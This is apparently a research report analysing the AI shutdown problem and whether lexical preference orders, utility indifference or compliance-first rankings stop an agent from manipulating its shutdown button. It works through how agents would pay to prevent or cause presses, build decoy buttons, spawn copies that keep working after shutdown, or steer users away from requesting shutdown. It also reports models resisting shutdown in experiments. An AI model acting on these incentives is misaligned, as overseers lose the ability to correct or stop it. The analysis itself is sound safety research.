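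The agent also satisfies Patience whenever k and l are greater than 1. Save, Keep and Spend have the same length, and any press comes at the same timestep in all three, so they tie on tier 1 and the agent compares them on tier 2. Save has (k − 1)e more facts than Keep, and Keep has (l − 1)e more than Spend. Giving the button strict priority doesn't change how the agent trades facts at one timestep for facts at another, so the Third Theorem applies to the agent.

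An agent with several task tiers, such as facts and then electricity, would need a list of numbers at each timestep instead of a single utility. Thornley states the theorem only for single utilities, but the same argument works with lists. The proof uses the utilities only to describe trajectories and relies on the agent's preferences between those trajectories.

One kind of lexical order escapes the theorem. It puts utility at timestep 1 in tier 1, utility at timestep 2 in tier 2, and so on. An agent with this order never gives up anything now for a later gain, however large, so it violates Minimal Patience. It would give up no utility at an earlier timestep to manipulate the button at a later one. But it would be useless for any task that needs investment, and it would still choose Prevent if doing so required no sacrifice and staying on gave it more utility at the next timestep.

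### Finite and unlimited prices

The price of manipulation is the most task value the agent would give up to manipulate the button. The prices below are original calculations.

In the running example, Prevent gives an expected task value of 9 and Leave gives 5. Suppose that to choose Prevent, the agent must now give up c units of task value up front, whether or not people later press the button. An agent that cares only about the task compares 9 − c with 5. It chooses Prevent if c is less than 4 and is indifferent if c is exactly 4, so the most it will give up is 4 units.

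The timing of the payment matters. If the agent paid only when it kept running, Prevent would be worth 0.9 × (10 − c), and the price would be about 4.44. With payment up front, the price is

(reduction in the probability of a press) × (value of staying on − value of shutting down) = 0.4 × 10 = 4.

The most the agent would give up to manipulate its button is finite, and it shrinks as manipulation becomes less effective. If Prevent reduced the probability of a press by only 0.01, the agent would give up at most 0.1.

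Suppose the agent has a lexical order with the button's status in tier 1 and the value of the task in tier 2. The running example has only one possible press, so an order that favours an unpressed button can give an outcome a tier 1 score of 1 if the button stays unpressed and 0 otherwise. An order that favours a pressed button reverses these scores.

| Option | Task only | Unpressed first, then task | Pressed first, then task |
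|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 5 | (0.5, 5) | (0.5, 5) |
| Prevent, cost 3 | 6 | (0.9, 6) | (0.1, 6) |
| Prevent, cost 5 | 4 | (0.9, 4) | (0.1, 4) |
| Prevent, cost 1,000 | −991 | (0.9, −991) | (0.1, −991) |
| Cause, cost 1,000 | −999 | (0.1, −999) | (0.9, −999) |

If we measure the sacrifice in facts, each lexical agent will give up any number of them to get the button into the state it prefers. The agent that cares only about the task chooses Prevent if it must give up 3 facts, but not 5. The agent that ranks an unpressed button first chooses Prevent in both cases, and would still choose it if it had to give up 1,000 facts, because 0.9 is greater than 0.5 and it considers facts only to break a tie. The agent that ranks a pressed button first will give up 1,000 facts to choose Cause, which the task-only agent would not choose even if it lost no facts by doing so.

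Making manipulation less effective does not reduce how much a lexical agent would give up for it. If Prevent reduced the probability of a press by one in a trillion, the agent that ranks an unpressed button first would still give up any amount for it, while the task-only agent would give up at most 10 trillionths of a unit.

Strict priority can make manipulation worse, even though it is meant to stop an agent from trading obedience for success. The Third Theorem implies only that a patient agent will make some sacrifice to affect the button, but if the button's status is in tier 1, there is no limit to what the agent will sacrifice.

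This also rules out a remedy that Thornley considers promising for other agents. He suggests training agents to be impatient by giving them less reward for facts they discover later. Impatient agents would pay less for manipulation, but they would also be less useful. He says the key question is whether humans can ensure that manipulation always costs more than the agent will pay. If the button's status is in tier 1, no cost is high enough. Discounting later facts affects only tier 2. Discounting the button's later status shrinks the difference in tier 1, but removes it only if the agent disregards that status completely.

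Ranking the button's status below the task has a much smaller effect. An agent that ranks the task first and an unpressed button second will choose Prevent at any cost up to and including 4. The second tier only breaks the tie at exactly 4, so the limit is the same as for an agent that cares only about the task.

Benavoli and colleagues summarise Thornley's first two theorems when they introduce their lexical proposal, but not the third. Their tier 1 concerns following the shutdown instruction, not the status of the button itself, so we need to calculate separately how much an agent that puts compliance first would give up to manipulate the button.

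### When Pareto Indifference fails

Pareto Indifference does not take into account how the agent behaved towards the button. Suppose two trajectories both have the vector ⟨3, 5, shutdown⟩, but in one of them the agent tried to block the button at timestep 1 and failed. Pareto Indifference requires the agent to be indifferent between them, but if one of the agent's tiers penalizes attempts at manipulation, it prefers the trajectory without the attempt. The vector then no longer determines a trajectory's rank, and the Third Theorem does not apply.

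This does not guarantee that the agent will leave the button alone. If it ranks the task first and counts attempts in tier 2, Prevent at cost c has the list (9 − c, −1) and Leave has (5, 0). The agent still chooses Prevent at any cost below 4, although it violates Pareto Indifference. If it counts attempts in tier 1 instead, Prevent has (−1, 9 − c) and Leave has (0, 5), so it chooses Leave even when c = 0.

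Whether Pareto Indifference fails also depends on what the utilities measure. If an agent deducts 1,000 points for each attempt, we can include that deduction in its utility at the timestep of the attempt. Two trajectories that differ in an attempt then have different utilities, so the agent can satisfy Pareto Indifference. Thornley suggests that we might think of the aversion this way, as another disadvantage of manipulation to be weighed against the benefits. He worries that an agent could behave well in training and then meet an opportunity in deployment attractive enough to outweigh its aversion. If the task in the running example were worth 10,000 points, Prevent would gain 4,000, and the agent would still give up as much as 3,000 for it after the deduction. When the aversion has strict priority, no fixed deduction can replace it, because a large enough gain in facts would outweigh any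 deduction.

Thorstad's objection to the First Theorem also applies to the Third, which he does not discuss. If an agent cares about complying with shutdown requests but its utilities measure only the task, it can violate Pareto Indifference once someone has made a request. How much it would give up to resist then depends on how much weight it gives to the request.

A tier that counts attempts at manipulation can rank two trajectories differently only if they differ in the attempts it counts. Thornley points out that an agent trained not to block people's access to the button might instead mislead them, threaten them, build a decoy button or create copies of itself that ignore the real one. He adds that, if the Third Theorem is a guide, patient agents will often pay significant costs to find methods their training did not cover. Suppose tier 1 counts blocking but not decoys, and the task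 is in tier 2. A trajectory with a decoy then ties on tier 1 with an otherwise identical trajectory without one. If a decoy reduces the probability of a press as much as Prevent does in the running example, the agent will pay up to 4 for it, as much as an agent with no aversion to manipulation would.

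## Do results about agents with a single utility function reach lexical agents?

Results about agents with a single utility function apply to lexical agents in any decision problem with finitely many options. The proofs that predate Thornley's do not cover lexical agents directly, because they assume that the agent maximises the expected value of a real-valued utility function. A lexical agent has no such function, since its preferences violate continuity. But in a finite problem, for each lexical agent there is an expected utility maximiser that makes the same choices. If a theorem shows that this maximiser manipulates the button, the lexical agent manipulates it too.

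### Two utility functions and a button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent that takes a first action, a₁, observes whether its programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and then takes a final action. The programmers have written two utility functions. The normal one, U_N, is their first attempt at specifying their goals and may contain mistakes. The other, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function, U, that meets the three requirements of the shutdown problem and has the agent pursue U_N when nobody presses the button. U must also give the agent reason to build other agents only insofar as those agents obey shutdown commands.

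The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose that after a press the agent gets a fixed payoff, s, for shutting down and a lower payoff for carrying on. The agent then shuts down whatever the value of s, but the size of s also affects what the agent does beforehand.

Suppose that if the agent leaves the button alone, the button stays unpressed with probability q and the agent then gets v. Preventing a press costs χ, which the agent loses only if it keeps running, and raises the probability of staying on by δ. The expected values are

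- Leave: qv + (1 − q)s
- Prevent: (q + δ)(v − χ) + (1 − q − δ)s

Prevent is better whenever s < v − χ − qχ/δ. This is the first theorem in *Corrigibility*: if the payoff for shutting down is too low, the agent will accept some loss to keep the button unpressed. The second theorem is that if the payoff is too high, the agent will accept some loss to get the button pressed. It might even do deliberate harm to make its programmers press it.

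The table applies both theorems to the running example, where v is 10, q is 0.5 and each kind of manipulation changes the probability of a press by 0.4. The numbers are original to this report.

| Cost of manipulation | Agent prevents a press if s is below | Agent causes a press if s is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 7.75 | 10.25 |
| 0.1 | 9.775 | 10.025 |

If manipulation lowers the agent's utility by 2, any payoff between 5.5 and 10.5 keeps the agent from interfering with the button. As this loss gets smaller, the safe range shrinks towards 10, the value of the task. Soares and colleagues note that an approximate payoff may be enough when the loss is large, but that it has to be more exact as the loss shrinks.

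### The indifference repair

The programmers may not know what the task will be worth, and its value can change while the agent works. An agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery acquires a reason to stay on. Armstrong's correcting term, the basis of a technique called utility indifference, deals with this by adjusting the shutdown payoff:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed, a₁] − E[U_S | pressed, a₁]

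Here E[U_N | not pressed, a₁] is the value of U_N that the agent expects if it takes the action a₁ and nobody presses the button. The correction adds the value the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. a₁ is then worth E[U_N | not pressed, a₁] whether or not anybody presses the button.

Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down after a press and will not give up any U_N just to change the probability of a press. They also prove that, before it observes the button, the agent acts exactly like a U_N maximiser that believes nobody will press the button. This has two bad consequences.

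One concerns the agent's subsystems. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and could make the machinery stop when somebody presses the button. The agent will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to add this feature, even if U_S severely penalises machinery that keeps running, because the correction makes up for any utility the penalty subtracts from what the agent expects from shutting down.

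The other is an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm. If an existing arm would press the button on heads, the agent has a reason to remove it. An agent that cannot reach its button might commit to behaving destructively if it has bad luck, so that people press the button for it.

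Soares and colleagues think counterfactual reasoning might solve the second problem. They think the first is harder, because compensating the agent for what it loses in a shutdown is central to the technique.

The correction also doesn't remove reasons to press or disable the button that come from the agent's normal reward. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) demonstrates this with a simulated agent that makes cars. The agent has a reason not to press or disable the button if doing so reduces the number of cars, but prefers to do so if it increases the number. The proposed safeguard is to build the button so that tampering uses substantial resources. The timing of the compensation matters too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that gives the agent whatever reward it would expect once it has reached the state where the button applies. If reaching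 that state is a setback, the agent can still gain by avoiding it.

### Results that carry over directly

Soares and colleagues suggest that a solution may require abandoning utility maximisation altogether, but they don't say what should replace it. A lexical order is one alternative, which gives up continuity but keeps the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Soares and colleagues' proofs compare real-number expected values, so as written they do not cover agents with lexical preferences.

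Some arguments about expected utility maximisers don't depend on numerical utilities. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* considers an agent that spends resources to move from one outcome where the button stays unpressed to a better one, but spends none to move between either of these and an outcome where somebody presses the button. The reasoning of Thornley's Second Theorem shows that no agent with complete and transitive preferences can behave this way. The post states this conclusion for standard expected utility maximisers, but it applies equally to lexical agents.

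The results about utility indifference also apply to lexical agents, because their proofs only add, subtract and average utilities, which works for lists as well as single numbers. (This extension is original.) If a designer applies the correction in every tier, the lexical agent ranks its first actions by the list of values it expects from U_N given no press, so it has the same two failings. Suppose tier 1 of U_S deducts a point for every machine that keeps running after a press, and tier 1 of U_N is always 0. The correction adds those points back, so all actions tie on tier 1. The agent will then leave the machines without a stop mechanism to avoid losing a trivial amount of task value in tier 2, even though the designer gave stopping them strict priority.

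### Replacing strict priority with a large weight

The two theorems about the shutdown payoff compare s with a numerical threshold, so extending them to lexical agents requires a different argument. The argument below uses an equivalence that is standard in operations research, but its application to shutdown is original.

Suppose a lexical agent has finitely many options, each with a list (t₁, t₂) of expected values. Let d be the smallest nonzero difference in tier 1 between any two options, and D the largest difference in tier 2. Choose a weight w greater than D/d and give each option the single score

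wt₁ + t₂.

This score ranks the options exactly as the lexical order does. If option A is ahead of option B in tier 1, it is ahead by at least d, which adds at least wd to its lead in the score. Since wd is greater than D, B cannot make up the difference in tier 2. If A and B tie in tier 1, the scores differ only by the difference in tier 2. (If all the options tie in tier 1, any weight works.)

For example, if the smallest difference in tier 1 is 0.01 and the largest in tier 2 is 40, any weight above 4,000 on tier 1 works. The hardest case is a choice between (0, 0) and (−0.01, 40), where the lexical agent chooses the first. The first option scores 0 under any weight. The second scores −0.01 with a weight of 4,001, which preserves the lexical order, and 0.01 with a weight of 3,999, which reverses it.

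Because t₁ and t₂ are expected values, the score is the expected value of an ordinary utility function, which adds w times the tier 1 value of each outcome to its tier 2 value. An agent that maximises the score therefore satisfies continuity. If the order has more than two tiers, one can merge the lowest two in this way and then work upwards. The method also works for problems with several steps, provided the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations, as in the model of Soares and colleagues. One then takes d and D over all the comparisons the agent makes, including those after it has observed the button.

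If the agent can also randomise, it has infinitely many lotteries to rank, and the two rankings disagree about some of them. In the earlier example, X was (0, 10), Y was (0, 5) and Z was (−1, 10), so a weight of 6 is enough to rank these three options as the lexical agent does. An even chance of X or Z has the list (−0.5, 10). The lexical agent ranks this lottery below Y, but the lottery's weighted score is 7, and Y's is 5. Both agents still choose X, because in either ranking a mixture is never better than the best option in it.

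Published versions of the result concern linear programs, in which one chooses quantities within linear limits to maximise or minimise linear objectives. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Linear Programming using Grossone Methodology*, by Cococcioni, Pappalardo and Sergeyev, reports that if the set of permitted choices is bounded, some finite weight always turns a lexical problem into one with a single objective. This holds even though the choices form a continuum, because the set has finitely many corners and at least one corner is always optimal. According to the paper, finding the weight can take longer than solving for each objective in turn. Its method avoids the search by giving the lower objectives infinitesimal weights. This restores a single utility function, but its values are no longer real numbers.

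### What this implies about manipulation

Suppose a theorem shows that every expected utility maximiser of a certain kind manipulates the button in some finite problem. If a lexical agent has a large-weight counterpart of that kind, it manipulates the button too, because the two make the same choice. But the counterpart must meet the theorem's conditions. The first theorem in *Corrigibility*, for instance, applies only if the payoff for shutting down is below the threshold.

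Suppose a lexical agent ranks an unpressed button first and the task second, and can choose only Leave or Prevent. Its counterpart with a single utility function values staying on at w plus the value of the task, and shutting down at 0. If Prevent lowers the task's value by χ, again only when the agent keeps running, the threshold is w + 10 − 2.25χ. When χ is 1,000, the threshold is above 0 if w is greater than 2,240, which is also the value of D/d. The theorem therefore applies to every counterpart with w above 2,240, so the lexical agent will give up 1,000 in task value to prevent a press. The same reasoning works for any other χ, with a different minimum w. For an order that ranks a pressed button first, the second theorem applies instead.

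Soares and colleagues object to penalising an agent for manipulation because, like Thornley, they expect the agent to look for methods that the penalty does not cover. They think it unwise to run such a search even if one expects it to fail, and compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. The objection also applies to a tier that counts manipulation, because in a finite problem such a tier works like a very large penalty.

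They also warn against telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs", since it might use valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. A lexical agent treats a tier 1 concern this way whenever more checking would improve its tier 1 value.

### Where the equivalence fails

The weight needed depends on the problem. If the largest difference in tier 2 rises from 40 to 40,000, the weight in the example has to exceed 4 million. No single weight works for every problem, because for any weight w the agent could face a choice between (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01w + 1). The lexical agent chooses the first option, but the second has the higher score, 1 rather than 0.

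A claim about infinitely many problems at once may therefore fail for lexical agents even if it is true of every expected utility maximiser. In the running example, every agent with a single finite scale has a finite price of manipulation, but the lexical agent has no finite price because it will pay any finite cost. For each cost, some weight makes a single-scale agent willing to pay it too, but no one weight does this for all costs.

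Some families of problems do share a weight. Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, prove this for linear programs that differ only in the numerical limits on their constraints, such as the amounts of available resources. Whenever a solution can be improved, one of a finite set of directions improves it, and this set depends on the rates at which activities use resources, but not on how much is available. The weight depends on those rates and on the objectives' coefficients. A factory that receives more steel can keep its old weight, but it may need a new one if each car becomes more valuable.

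With infinitely many options, differences in tier 1 can become arbitrarily small, so there may be no adequate weight even for a single problem. Suppose an agent chooses a speed x between 0 and 1, with a task value of x and a probability x² of breaking a rule. (This example is original.) A lexical agent that puts the rule first chooses 0. An agent with weight w maximises x − wx², so it chooses x = 1/(2w) for any w of at least 1/2. With a weight of 4,000 the speed is only 0.000125, but no finite weight brings it down to 0, so every weighted agent accepts some risk of breaking the rule. If the risk were x rather than x², any weight above 1 would be enough, so a continuum of options does not always cause this problem.

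Unbounded task value can also make every weight too small. Sugishita and Carvalho give an example in which penalties for breaking a constraint fail for this reason. A leader chooses a number u, and a follower responds with the smallest number v that is at least u and at least −1. The leader wants u to be as low as possible, but v must not be negative, so the best choice is u = 0. Suppose the constraint is replaced with a penalty of M for each unit by which v falls below 0. Once u is below −1, v stays at −1 and the penalty stays at M, but the leader still gains by lowering u. However large M is, the leader does better by breaking the constraint. If an agent could gain unlimited task value by manipulating its button, every finite penalty for the attempt would fail in the same way, but this would not show that an agent with a strict priority against manipulating the button would manipulate it.

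## Does putting compliance first and the task second remove the incentive?

Putting compliance first does not remove the incentive to interfere with the shutdown button. An agent that ranks compliance with shutdown commands strictly above its task will shut down when people press the button, whatever the task is worth. But before anyone presses it, the agent can expect to comply with whichever command it gets, so its preference for compliance gives it no reason to leave the button alone, and it may have reason to interfere for the sake of the task. If there is even a tiny chance that a shutdown will fail, the agent will give up any amount of task value to keep people from pressing the button.

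Benavoli and colleagues make the strongest case for the opposite answer, concluding that an order with compliance in tier 1 and the task in tier 2 solves the shutdown problem.

### A robot, a human and a command

They start from the assistance game, in which a robot tries to maximise a human's utility but has to learn what that utility is. In their version, the human sends the robot a message containing some of her preferences, and the robot learns from it and then acts.

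To model shutdown, they write each act as a pair [a, x]. The first entry is 1 if the robot shuts down and 0 if it keeps running, and x is what happens with the task. The human's message also contains a command, a\*, which is 1 for "shut down" and 0 for "keep running". The robot can then

- do nothing, which means carrying out the command and leaving the task at its status quo, [a\*, o];
- BLOCK, which means keeping running and doing [0, x];
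- CAUSE, which means shutting down and doing [1, y].

It can also defer to the human, an option they set aside at first. They want the robot's preferences to meet three desiderata:

- D1: if the command is to shut down, BLOCK is always worse than some other option.
- D2: if the command is to keep running, CAUSE is always worse than some other option.
- D3: preferences about shutting down do not depend on the task, and preferences about the task do not depend on shutting down.

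The idea behind D3 is that shutdown works like an emergency stop, which has the same value whatever the machine is doing. If there are finitely many acts and the preferences form a consistent ranking, D3 makes utility additive, so the value of [a, x] is one number for a plus another for x.

### Why a finite bonus runs out

Their Proposition 6 states that, given D3, D1 and D2 can both hold for every task only if the value of shutting down depends on the command. Suppose instead that shutting down and running each had a fixed value, and that tasks were worth between 0 and 10. D1 would require shutting down to be worth over 10 more than running, because otherwise the robot would disobey for a good enough task. But D2 would require running to be worth over 10 more than shutting down, so the two could not both hold.

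If developers train a robot on examples of human preferences but leave out the command, it will learn to always prefer whichever of shutdown and running most of the examples favour, so either D1 or D2 will fail. Even if the examples include the command, there may be too few of them for the robot to learn the pattern. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building in the value of compliance and having the robot learn only the value of the task.

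One way to put compliance first is to give the robot a bonus whenever it obeys a command. If each task is worth between 0 and 10, a bonus of 11 is enough for a single task. But a robot that ignores a shutdown command may be able to finish several tasks, and their values add up. It could gain up to 30 from three tasks and up to 1,000 from a hundred. The required bonus grows with the number of tasks, so no finite bonus is always large enough.

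An infinite bonus for obedience doesn't work either. Infinity plus 5 and infinity plus 10 are both infinity, so an obedient robot would get the same score for good work as for bad. According to Benavoli and colleagues, this explains why it is hard to design agents that are both useful and willing to shut down.

Their Proposition 7 replaces the bonus with two tiers. The first tier is 1 if the robot's behaviour matches the command and 0 otherwise, and the second is the value of the task.

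| Command | Robot keeps running | Robot shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running | (1, task value) | (0, task value) |
| Shut down | (0, task value) | (1, task value) |

For a fixed, finite set of acts, the two-tier order gives the same ranking as a large enough bonus for compliance, which is another case of strict priority being equivalent to a large weight. The two-tier order is better than a bonus when nobody knows in advance how many tasks there will be. It also lets the robot distinguish between good and bad work whenever it obeys.

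### Obedience after a press

Suppose that people have pressed the button, and that the robot could complete work worth a million points by carrying on. Shutting down has the list (1, 0) and carrying on has (0, 1,000,000), so the robot shuts down. It would do so however much the work was worth. It also won't shut down without a command, even if shutting down would help the task. This meets the first requirement of the shutdown problem without anyone having to guess how much the robot could gain by disobeying.

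Current training does not guarantee such obedience. Thorstad cites an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when they had no instruction to allow it. With an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction", Grok 4 still resisted in 2 per cent of runs, whereas a robot with the two-tier order would never choose to resist.

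### What happens before the command

The second requirement of the shutdown problem, that the agent not try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, is separate from obedience. The 2015 criteria, which *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* reproduces, also list the two separately.

In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, the robot already has the command when it acts. BLOCK therefore means disobeying a command to shut down, and CAUSE means shutting down without one. Neither covers stopping the human from giving a command or getting the human to give one. D1 and D2 both concern obedience and don't bear on the second requirement.

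D1 and D2 each compare two entries in the same row of the table of lists, because the command is fixed. Neither covers an agent that can influence the command and so choose between rows. The best entries in the two rows are equally good in tier 1, because running when told to run and shutting down when told to shut down both score 1.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) uses a model in which the agent makes one decision before the human chooses whether to request shutdown, and a second about whether to obey. For example, a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or it might open a new chat window after the user has asked. Putting compliance first rules out opening the new window but not steering the conversation.

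We can add the same step to the model of Benavoli and colleagues. This extension and the calculations that follow from it are original to this report. The agent first chooses Prevent, Leave or Cause, then receives a command, and then acts. It predicts that it will obey either command, because obeying scores higher in tier 1. Prevent, Leave and Cause therefore all have a tier 1 value of 1, so the agent chooses among them by tier 2.

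Tier 2 gives the agent a reason to interfere only if shutdown affects what it can achieve. In the original model it doesn't, because every way of doing the task is available whether or not the robot shuts down, so the robot has no reason to care which command it gets. Real agents can usually achieve less if they shut down. D3 doesn't prevent this, because it requires preferences about the task to be independent of shutdown but doesn't restrict which tasks a switched-off robot can carry out.

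If the agent can achieve a task value of V when running and W after shutting down, then with the running example's probabilities, choosing Prevent instead of Leave raises its expected task value by 0.4 × (V − W). When V is 10 and W is 0, the gain is 4, the same as for an agent that cares only about the task.

The gap between V and W can be small. Benavoli and colleagues mention an aeroplane's autopilot, which people can safely switch off because a qualified pilot can take over. If the task is a safe landing and the pilot lands just as well, W equals V and the autopilot has no reason to interfere. If the pilot lands better, W is higher than V and the autopilot has a reason to get itself switched off. Good backups can therefore weaken the incentive to prevent a press, but they do so by changing the tier 2 values, and they would do the same for an agent with no compliance tier.

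An agent that can influence the command needs some way of comparing the two rows, even though each describes the human's preferences given only one command. If the designer adds a constant to the values in the "shut down" row, in either tier, the expected value in each tier still changes linearly with the probability of a press. Leave has the middle probability, so it can never be better than both Prevent and Cause. At best, the designer can choose constants that make all three tie, for example by adding 10 to the task value after a press. This adjustment is Armstrong's correcting term, and it has the failings that Soares and colleagues found.

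Benavoli and colleagues recognise part of this gap. They write that they have not discussed the temporal dimension of decision making, and they cite Thornley's point that an agent may accept a loss now so that it can manipulate its shutdown button later. They leave the problem open.

### Different ways to score compliance

"Put compliance first" could mean several things. A designer could deduct a point when people press the button and the agent keeps running, award a point when they press it and the agent shuts down, or award a point whenever the agent's behaviour matches the command, as Benavoli and colleagues do. Under all three rules, shutting down after a press scores higher than carrying on, but the rules differ on what the agent should do before a press.

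The table applies them to the running example, with press probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The chance that a shutdown fails even though the agent tries to obey is d < 1. The last column shows what the agent gives up by manipulating.

| What tier 1 scores | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Agent chooses | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, shutdown always works | 0 | 0 | 0 | Prevent | 4 |
| Violations, shutdown fails with chance d | −0.1d | −0.5d | −0.9d | Prevent | No limit |
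| Obeyed presses, shutdown always works | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Cause | No limit |
| Match with the command, shutdown always works | 1 | 1 | 1 | Prevent | 4 |
| Match with the command, shutdown fails with chance d | 1 − 0.1d | 1 − 0.5d | 1 − 0.9d | Prevent | No limit |

If the agent first minimizes the number of violations, and shutdown always works, it expects no violations whichever action it takes. The three actions therefore tie on compliance, and the agent chooses Prevent because that is best for the task.

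If shutdowns can fail, each press of the shutdown button carries a risk of a violation. The agent can reduce this risk by making presses less likely, because it can't fail to carry out a command it never receives. Since compliance is in tier 1, the agent will sacrifice any amount of task value to reduce the risk.

Rewarding obedience instead of penalising disobedience reverses the problem. Each obeyed press adds a point, so the agent will sacrifice its whole task to get people to press the button. Allowing for failed shutdowns multiplies all three scores by 1 − d, which leaves their order unchanged.

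Matching the command avoids rewarding presses as such, because continuing to run without a press scores just as well. But it is sensitive to accidents of both kinds. Suppose the agent may also crash when nobody has pressed the button, with probability e. If the probability of a press is r, the probability of a mismatch is

rd + (1 − r)e = e + r(d − e).

If d is greater than e, the agent wants fewer presses, and if e is greater than d, it wants more. Tier 1 ties only if d and e are exactly equal. Take a switch that fails once in a thousand presses (d = 0.001) and an agent that crashes twice in a thousand runs without a press (e = 0.002). The probability of a match is 0.9981 after Prevent, 0.9985 after Leave and 0.9989 after Cause. The agent will give up any amount of task value to get people to press the button, because doing so raises the probability of a match by 0.0004 over Leave.

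### A very small chance of failure

These choices are the same for any d above zero. An agent that counts violations would give up at most 4 units of task value to manipulate if d is zero, but any amount if d is even one in a trillion.

An agent with a single utility function does not make this jump. Suppose it loses 1,000 points for each violation and gets no task value from a failed shutdown. The most it would give up is then 4 + 400d points, which is 4.0004 when d is one in a million and 8 when d is one in a hundred.

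Designers are unlikely to get d down to exactly zero, or to convince the agent that they have. The agent acts on its own beliefs, so a slight doubt about the switch has the same effect as a real fault. Carey and Everitt point out that shutting down is not as simple for advanced systems as it is for simple ones. Switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has passed its work to other agents may achieve little. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how people can interrupt AI agents, adds that whether a system can be halted depends partly on what the surrounding program may do and who controls its permissions. The agent's preference ranking doesn't determine either of these.

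Benavoli and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with other rules. A robot that gives "do not kill" strict priority might refuse to fetch coffee by car, because any drive has some chance of killing someone. They think shutdown commands are more tractable because the instruction is fairly clear, people can model its consequences, and infrastructure such as the pilot can bring the system to a safe state. This answers the worry about what happens after a successful shutdown. But if shutdown can fail, the robot might still refuse to fetch the coffee, because people are more likely to press the button if they see it driving, and each press is a chance for shutdown to fail.

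The compliance tier does have one good effect when d is above zero, which is to give the agent a reason to repair a faulty switch. The probability of a violation is rd, and a more reliable switch lowers d. But the agent still has a reason to prevent presses unless the repair makes d exactly zero. If it can halve d, the probability of a violation falls from 0.5d to 0.25d. Choosing Prevent as well lowers it to 0.05d, so the agent will do both.

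### Scoring the decision or the result

A designer might try to avoid the unlimited incentive by judging compliance only by the agent's decisions. An agent that tries to shut down and fails then commits no violation, so tier 1 ties again and the incentive falls back to 4.

This opens a loophole. Carey and Everitt separate the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself because an earlier action, such as creating other agents that do not take orders, may prevent the shutdown from taking effect. Suppose that before anyone presses the button, the agent makes a copy to finish the task. If people then press the button, the agent decides to shut down and scores perfectly on tier 1. The copy earns the full 10 points whether or not the button is pressed, while choosing Leave earns an expected 5, so the agent would give up as much as 5 points to make the copy. Scoring results, including what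 the copies do, closes the loophole, but then there is again no limit to how many points the agent would give up.

Carey and Everitt's definitions suggest another way to score compliance. They distinguish two kinds of obedience:

- An agent is obedient on distribution if there is no chance that people request shutdown and the agent keeps running.
- An agent is obedient in the full sense if it would certainly shut down in response to a request, even if people would never in fact make one.

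The first corresponds to counting violations, so an agent that would ignore a request can still satisfy it by making sure nobody ever makes one. The second concerns what would happen if someone intervened and made the request. If tier 1 measures the probability of shutdown given such an intervention, the score is 1 − d after Prevent, Leave and Cause alike, provided that none of them tampers with the switch. The agent can no longer improve its score by avoiding requests, so it would no longer sacrifice an unlimited number of tier 2 points to avoid them. It also has a reason to keep the switch working even if presses are unlikely. But the three actions tie again on tier 1, and tier 2 leads the agent to sacrifice up to 4 points to choose Prevent.

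Carey and Everitt also require more than obedience. Their constrained algorithm resembles a compliance-first order because it optimizes reward only among policies that meet certain conditions. It also requires the human to be vigilant, meaning that she requests shutdown whenever she expects it to leave her better off, and the agent to be cautious, meaning that shutting it down never leaves her worse off than a neutral baseline. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant human would have no reason to switch it off.

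Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition limits interference in only one direction, because it lets the human request shutdown more often than necessary. An agent could therefore satisfy it by provoking requests. Both conditions also refer to the human's true utility function, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who had that function could simply build an agent to maximise it.

### When a press carries information

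In the running example, the probability of a press doesn't depend on whether the task is worth doing. In an assistance game, the robot is trying to help the human, and her decision whether to press may be evidence of whether the task is worth doing. Tier 2 might then favour leaving the button alone, which makes this the most promising defence of the compliance-first order.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. The paper proves that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for her.

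As an invented example, suppose the robot thinks its task is worth 20 to the human with probability 0.75 and −20 with probability 0.25. Acting at once has an expected value of 10, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide, a rational human stops it exactly when the task is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.75 × 20 = 15. The robot leaves the off switch alone because it expects the human to use the switch well.

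If the human instead presses the switch at random in a quarter of cases, waiting is worth only 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, and the robot acts at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when the human's choice is random and unrelated to the value of the action, waiting is never better than both of the other options.

Benavoli and colleagues extend these results to a robot that learns the human's utility from her stated preferences. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will defer to her only when it is uncertain about that utility. In 1,000 simulations where the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons, a robot that kept only a single best estimate of the utility never deferred. They then apply the results to the second tier of their lexical order, assuming that the human may be mistaken about the task but not about whether she wants the robot to shut down.

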